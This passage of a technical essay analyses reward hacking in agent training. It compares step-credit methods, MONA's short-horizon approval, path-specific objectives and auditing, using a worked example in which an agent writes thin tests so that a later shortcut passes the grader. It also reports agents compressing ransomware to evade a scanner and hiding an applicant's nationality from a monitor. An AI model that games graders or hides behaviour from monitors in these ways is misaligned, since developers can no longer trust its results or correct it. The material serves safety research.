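Rahman and colleagues' blended formula shows when this happens. Suppose the verdict is always correct, and the judge approves an average of 70% of the steps in an honest attempt. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ then earns $0.28 + 0.6p$ on average. An empty attempt fails, but it still earns 0.4 because its steps contain nothing to reject. The honest attempt earns more only if $p$ is above 0.2. The added reward would therefore do little harm on problems that the policy often solves, but it would teach the policy to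 write empty answers on hard ones. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with an accuracy below 4%, which is far below this threshold.

A possible repair, based on RUDDER's final correction, is to subtract the sum of the step scores at the end of the episode. Splitting a solution into more steps would then not increase the total reward. The repair works only if the learner credits each step separately and also counts later rewards. Plain GRPO uses one total for the whole attempt, so the scores and the correction would cancel and the step information would be lost. A learner that looks only at immediate reward would still push the policy toward the inflated scores.

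The distinction does not depend on where the step scores come from. iStar's scores derive from the outcome checker's preferences, but the method adds them to the usual signal. Its advantage for a step in attempt $i$ is

$$A(a_t) = A^E_i + \alpha\,A^S(a_t)$$

where $A^E_i$ is the advantage of the whole attempt, $A^S$ is the advantage computed from the step scores, and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight. The ablation by Liu and colleagues that favoured this design on WebShop gave the same ranking on VisualSokoban, where it solved 93.0% of puzzles against 88.3% for the version that merges the two rewards first and 85.9% for outcome rewards alone. Their explanation was that credit should depend on final success.

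The formula does not enforce that condition. With $\alpha = 1$, a step with an advantage of +1.5 in a failed attempt with an advantage of −0.6 still receives +0.9, so training reinforces it. The two designs normalize and combine the signals differently, but either can reward a step in a failed attempt.

iStar does have a different protection. It keeps retraining its reward model on fresh attempts that the checker has sorted, while the scorers in the experiments of Rahman and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues stayed fixed. If a policy began to pad its attempts with steps that the reward model liked, and those attempts failed, the next round of training would lower the scores for such steps. This works only while the checker fails the padded attempts.

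Selective advantage comes closer to making step credit depend on success, since a sound step in a rejected solution gets no credit. It still led to longer and longer solutions, because the same learned judge decided both whether a step was sound and whether the solution had succeeded. This dependence protects against exploits of the step scores only when the check on success is separate from the step scorer and harder to fool.

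## Weaker, restricted or inspectable credit

When the check on success may be easy to fool, developers can change how training assigns credit as well as what it rewards. They can limit how far back in an episode credit reaches, make credit noisier, block it along particular routes, or leave it unchanged and inspect where it goes. These options differ in how much they hinder the learning of legitimate skills whose rewards come later, and in how much developers must know about an exploit beforehand.

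### The case for a short horizon

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts can understand to the area under a spotlight. Most research on oversight tries to widen the spotlight, while MONA keeps the agent inside it by giving a step credit only if an overseer can see the point of it. This works even if the overseer doesn't detect the exploit, as long as they don't prefer its first step to the sensible alternative.

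David Lindner, one of the MONA paper's core contributors, defended this reasoning on the podcast AXRP. He expects the early steps of a long exploit to look odd for the task, so that an overseer will score them below an ordinary step even without being able to say what is wrong.

Filan doubted that the test-writing experiment supports this. Easy tests are correct and the shortest to write, so a rater that checked only correctness wouldn't mark them down. Lindner replied that the rater, a language model instructed to check correctness, probably also had a mild bias towards more comprehensive tests. He thinks that bias is probably the main reason the MONA agents didn't drift into easy tests, and the team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. The same rater didn't stop the exploit under ordinary training, so the short horizon was necessary, but it may not have been sufficient without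 a rater that happened to favor comprehensive tests.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems. An agent trained with MONA will not learn harmful strategies that people can't follow, but it will also miss good ones, and they think a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn. In 2025 they judged that developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm, and advised more monitoring first. They make an exception when even rare disguised failures of a safety property are unacceptable and the monitor is not trustworthy. The advice depends on how capable agents are, so developers have to revisit it as agents improve.

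### Six ways to build the approval

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues list six sources in roughly decreasing order of safety. For the thin-tests example, the last column of the table gives the extra approval that thin tests would receive from each source, assuming the agent already takes the shortcut after thin tests and submits a full solution after thorough ones.

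| Source of the approval | Main weakness | Lead of thin tests |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out | 0, if the overseer would submit a full solution |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | The overseer has to see why a step helps | Probably negative |
| The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack | +4, if the question is about the measured score |
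| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the score | The overseer may complete a hack without noticing | +0.1, if the overseer takes the shortcut 1% of the time |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training | +4 |
| The overseer plays out the real episode and repeats the calculation of ordinary training | Identical to ordinary training | +4 |

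The order is only rough. In this example a prediction market does worse than an overseer who finishes the task, because traders who accurately forecast the measured score will include the exploit's effect in their prices. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second source to be the right choice in many cases, and their main language-model experiments used approval of that kind. Training can happen offline, so the overseer may even commission a research project to judge one step.

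Reward hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes, so Farquhar and colleagues rule out several automatic ways of producing step feedback, including the one used by Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method for scoring steps in mathematical solutions without human labels. The same rule also excludes replays, hindsight scores and preferences learned from an outcome checker. A more accurate credit model is therefore no substitute for approval, because exact credit favours thin tests and an overseer who values varied tests does not.

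Excluding outcomes from approval is a disadvantage when dealing with single-step hacks. In 2025, Liang and others proposed reducing sycophancy by showing raters a simulated outcome of the AI's action before they score it. MONA withholds this kind of information. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of approval and address single-step hacks by other means.

### How much capability a short horizon costs

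A one-step horizon doesn't have to limit the agent much if the approval is good enough. Approval that equals the future reward of the best policy loses nothing, as an earlier section explained, but it also teaches the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues prove a second result for approval based on an expert who isn't perfect. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the average return that the expert's policy $\pi$ collects from situation $s$, and let the approval for an action be the expert's expected return from the situation that follows. The trained agent then satisfies

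$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_\pi(s)$$

in every situation. The agent picks the best action at each step on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards, and a standard theorem says that a policy built this way is never worse than the expert's. Perfect imitation would only equal the expert. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that MONA can exceed human performance, though full-horizon training will typically earn more reward.

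The guarantee covers only the measured score. If the expert always writes thorough tests and a full solution, for a score of 6, thin and thorough tests get the same approval, because the expert would go on to score 6 with either. The agent then ends up as it does with a neutral overseer, 0.4 points ahead of the expert on the measured score and 0.6 points behind on the true one. If the expert takes the shortcut even 1% of the time, whether the tests are thin or thorough, thin tests get 0.1 points more approval. With exact approval and enough training, the agent would then settle on the full exploit.

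### Who assigns the credit

Cutting the horizon passes the credit assignment problem to the overseer, who has to decide at step 3 what the tests will be worth at step 20. Richard Ngo raised an objection along these lines in 2020, and Filan later put it to Lindner. In the objection, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time, and the overseer approves each paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. The imagined book contains pro-AI propaganda, but the overseer is persuaded by it or expects the book to sell. The first paragraph then gets high approval, and one-step training reinforces a plan that spans the whole book.

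Some algebra supports part of the objection. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, there is a long-horizon reward with the same best policy:

$$r(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Suppose the approval is 1 for thorough tests and 0 for thin ones, and the submission earns its measured score. If we treat the submission as the next decision and ignore the discount, the formula gives a reward of 1 − 6 = −5 for thorough tests and 0 − 10 = −10 for thin ones. An agent with full-horizon credit would then total −5 + 6 = 1 for honest work and −10 + 10 = 0 for the exploit, so it would choose honest work, as the one-step agent does.

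Writing the long-horizon reward, though, requires knowing that thin tests make a score of 10 achievable, while the one-step agent needs only an overseer who slightly prefers thorough tests. Approval also saves work, because the overseer has already assigned the credit that full-horizon training would have to recover from noisy returns.

An overseer might instead wait until the episode ends and approve each action knowing the outcome. This would make the judgements easier and more accurate. But an overseer fooled by the submission will also approve the steps that led to it, including writing thin tests, just as ordinary credit assignment would reward them. The safety benefit therefore depends on keeping information about outcomes from affecting the credit for early steps, whether an algorithm or a person assigns that credit.

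The disagreement is about whether an overseer can judge a step without forecasting its results. In test writing this seems possible, since a reviewer can approve varied inputs as good practice without thinking about the final score. When nobody knows what good practice is for a task, an overseer can rely on little except a forecast, and Ngo's objection is strong. Lindner accepts that a superhuman system could find ways to make a bad plan look good, but argues that training wouldn't push it to search for them, and that the plans it came across by default would probably look worse than plans people understand. This is plausible for elaborate schemes, but nobody has tested it with an agent more capable than its overseer.

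One-step training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues cite Ngo's warning about models that learn to optimize internally, and they concede that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. A model that acquired long-term goals in some other way could still pursue a multi-step hack.

### Noisier credit over the whole episode

Developers could keep the full horizon but deliberately make the credit less accurate, either by adding random noise to it or by not adopting a more precise method. This can protect against exploits that the agent tries less often than useful skills.

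The sample-size formula from the theory section shows how long the protection lasts. The table lists how many episodes with each kind of test are needed to detect that thin tests earn more reward, first under the starting policy and then once the agent takes the shortcut after thin tests but never after thorough ones.

| Variance of the noise in each return | Starting policy | After the agent learns the shortcut |
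|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 1 |
| 16 | 147 | 8 |
| 160 | about 1,300 | 80 |

Noise in the early credit doesn't stop the agent from reaching the right-hand column, because the reward for the shortcut arrives immediately. After that, the setup is easy to credit even with ten times the noise. Developers could add noise to the last step too, but that would slow all of the agent's learning.

Noise that averages zero also leaves the exploit's payoff 4 points ahead of honest work, so it only delays the exploit's discovery in training. A truncated horizon, by contrast, changes which tests the training objective favours at step 3. A tenfold larger batch cancels a tenfold increase in variance, and developers who want their agents to learn delayed skills have good reason to enlarge the batch. Noise also delays learning the honest bug-reproducing script by exactly as much as learning the exploit.

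Farquhar and colleagues criticise two common ways of weakening optimization: penalizing a policy for moving far from its starting point, and stopping training early. Neither the distance nor the length of training measures how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise, and developers can't tune the strength of either restraint if they can't detect the hack. The same criticisms apply to noise, which penalizes a behaviour for being rare and delayed, whether it is an exploit or a repair. Noise is useful mainly for delaying a hack, and only if developers use that time to check the agent against held-out tests.

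### Blocking chosen paths

A more selective approach leaves most long-range credit in place and removes only the part that travels through something the agent shouldn't try to influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), where they call the protected part of the environment the delicate state. The method compares each candidate action $a$ with a baseline action $\bar a$ in a causal model. The candidate takes effect along the allowed paths, and everything else behaves as though the agent had taken the baseline:

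$$\text{credit}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a \text{ on allowed paths},\ \bar a \text{ elsewhere})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[U(\bar a)\big]$$

where $U$ is the agent's objective. The agent then has no incentive to control the delicate state, even if the real environment would reward it for doing so. The reasoning uses the same kind of causal diagram as the proof for MONA. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects these diagrams to intention, and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to something it is trying to maximize. Without such a path the agent can still cause the outcome, but only as a side effect.

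In the thin-tests example, the tests affect the score in two ways. The agent reads them before it writes the solution, so they affect what it submits, and they also affect how strictly the grader judges the submission. The designers want to assign credit only for the first effect. A path-specific objective would let the agent read its own tests but would score the submission with a baseline suite. The table gives the average score when the agent takes the shortcut 90% of the time after writing thin tests and 10% of the time after writing thorough ones.

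| Tests used for grading | After thin tests | After thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 9.6 | 5.4 |
| A thorough baseline suite | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| A thin baseline suite | 9.6 | 6.4 |

With a thorough baseline, thin tests no longer have any advantage, and good tests still earn full credit across the seventeen steps for any improvement they make to the solution. If the baseline is thin, training still favours thin tests and the shortcut.

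Developers therefore have to know in advance which part of the environment is delicate, which paths run through it, and what a safe baseline would be. If an agent raised its score by editing the script that runs the tests, it would be using a path missing from the model, and the objective would not discourage it. The short horizon in MONA does not require this knowledge, because it cuts every path to later rewards, including those nobody has thought of. Path-specific credit is also redundant if the baseline is a thorough test suite for every task, because developers can grade with that suite. It is more useful where the baseline is easy to obtain, for example when it is the test folder as it stood before the agent changed it.

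### Credit that an auditor can read

Developers can also record where credit went and why, instead of restricting it. Return decomposition produces a readable number for each step, but not a reason for it. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the reasons from the verifier, the program that decides at the end whether the agent succeeded. A verifier usually combines several checks. In WebShop these include whether the item has the right size and colour and whether the price is within budget.

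The method first splits the verifier into its separate checks, which the paper calls atoms, and confirms that together they reproduce the original score, both on sample episodes and on deliberately altered ones. It then links actions to checks by fixed rules. An action gets a link if it changed something that the check reads, revealed evidence for it, made a final commitment such as a purchase, or broke a rule. Next it looks for a small set of checks that decided the result, by asking how the score would change if they had come out differently. This requires no new episodes, because only the inputs to the scoring rule change. Each action's advantage becomes

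$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \lambda\,\text{clip}(A^{\text{VICT}}_{i,t}, -c, c)$$

where $A_i$ is the usual signal for the whole attempt $i$, $A^{\text{VICT}}_{i,t}$ is the credit passed along the links to step $t$, $\lambda$ sets its weight, and $c$ limits its size. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the correction is zero. Training logs every other correction with the action, the check and the evidence that linked them.

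In one WebShop case, the agent chose the right colour and size but bought a T-shirt instead of a tuxedo shirt. Outcome-only training would penalize the whole attempt. Li and colleagues' illustration gives positive credit to the colour and size choices and negative credit to the purchase.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, VICT succeeded on 93.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.6% of WebShop tasks, against 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. The baseline figures are identical to those in the paper by Tan and colleagues, so Li and colleagues probably reused them instead of rerunning the baselines. Their ablations are more informative. When they shuffled the links between actions and checks while crediting the same number of actions, success fell to 79.4% and 67.3%, little better than GRPO. Rewarding the agent directly for each satisfied check gave 88.6% and 78.2%. The links therefore contain information about which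 actions mattered for the score. Building the adapters that expose the checks took 6.5 to 11.5 hours per domain.

Li and colleagues say that a logged link shows that an action was eligible for credit under the verifier's rules, not that the action was necessary. They don't claim that the correction leaves the best policy unchanged. They also would not extend the method to a language-model judge by asking it to invent criteria, because each criterion needs evidence that a program can check. The same caution applies to any scheme in which a model explains in words which step deserved the reward.

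Such a log would look reassuring even if the agent's tests were thin. Suppose the verifier checks that the tests are valid and that the submission passes them. The log would link step 3 to valid tests and step 20 to a passing submission in both an exploit episode and an honest one. It would omit coverage because the verifier never checks it. Comparing the separated checks with the original score wouldn't reveal the omission, since it would confirm only that they agree with a flawed verifier. The method might still help before training starts, because a developer who has to write out every check has a good chance of noticing that none of them concerns coverage.

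The size of the credit also doesn't show whether a step is a hack. Return decomposition gives the same large credit to writing thin tests, which looks like an ordinary step, as to writing a legitimate script that reproduces the bug. Credit can direct an auditor to one step out of twenty, which saves a lot of reading, but the auditor still has to open the file and judge it.

Two further comparisons would separate the cases. One is to compute the credit a second time from the true score on a sample of episodes. The table does this for an agent that takes the shortcut after 90% of thin tests and 10% of thorough ones:

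| Action at step 3 | Credit from the measured score | Credit from the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tests | +3.78 | −4.32 |
| Bug-reproducing script | +3.78 | +3.78 |

A step whose credit changes sign is a strong candidate for one that sets up a later reward hack. Finding these steps requires held-out tests or careful human review, but only for a sample of training episodes.

The other comparison uses replay. If the same shortcut passes with thin tests but fails with thorough ones, the tests changed only the grading. An honest script, by contrast, leads the agent to write a different and better repair. Without first building a causal model, an auditor could use these replay records to check the question behind path-specific objectives, which is whether an earlier action raised the reward by improving the work or by changing the grading. But the records would reveal only the exploits that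 occur in the replayed episodes.

### Auditing and training against the audit

An audit is informative only while the agent has no incentive to pass it. Suppose auditors catch ordinary thin tests half the time, and developers subtract 10 points from the reward whenever they do. The exploit then averages 5 points, less than the 6 for honest work. But if the agent finds a version of thin tests that auditors catch only 5% of the time, perhaps one with many different but easy inputs, that version averages 9.5 points and becomes the best policy. Every episode would then exploit the grader, but auditors would catch only 5% of the exploits, compared with half if there were no penalty.

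Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to selecting for bacteria that resist an antibiotic. In their example, an agent trained to make money begins sending ransomware, and a scanner of outgoing code detects it. If the scanner's verdict feeds into full-horizon training, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code to evade the scanner. They expect a MONA agent not to learn this, because compressing the code looks no more useful to the overseer than leaving it uncompressed.

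In their loan experiment, the ordinary agent hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. It still encoded nationality covertly in one run where the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that training rewarded open mentions of it. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. Concealment can therefore arise without pressure from a monitor, and keeping an audit out of the reward doesn't guarantee that the audit will catch everything.

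Developers can still act on audit findings by stopping the run, repairing the grader and training again from an earlier checkpoint. None of these steps rewards a particular episode for looking clean. Choosing among finished runs by their audit results is riskier, because it applies a weaker form of the same pressure as the penalty. If two agents exploited the grader equally often, the developers would keep the one whose thin tests the auditors missed.
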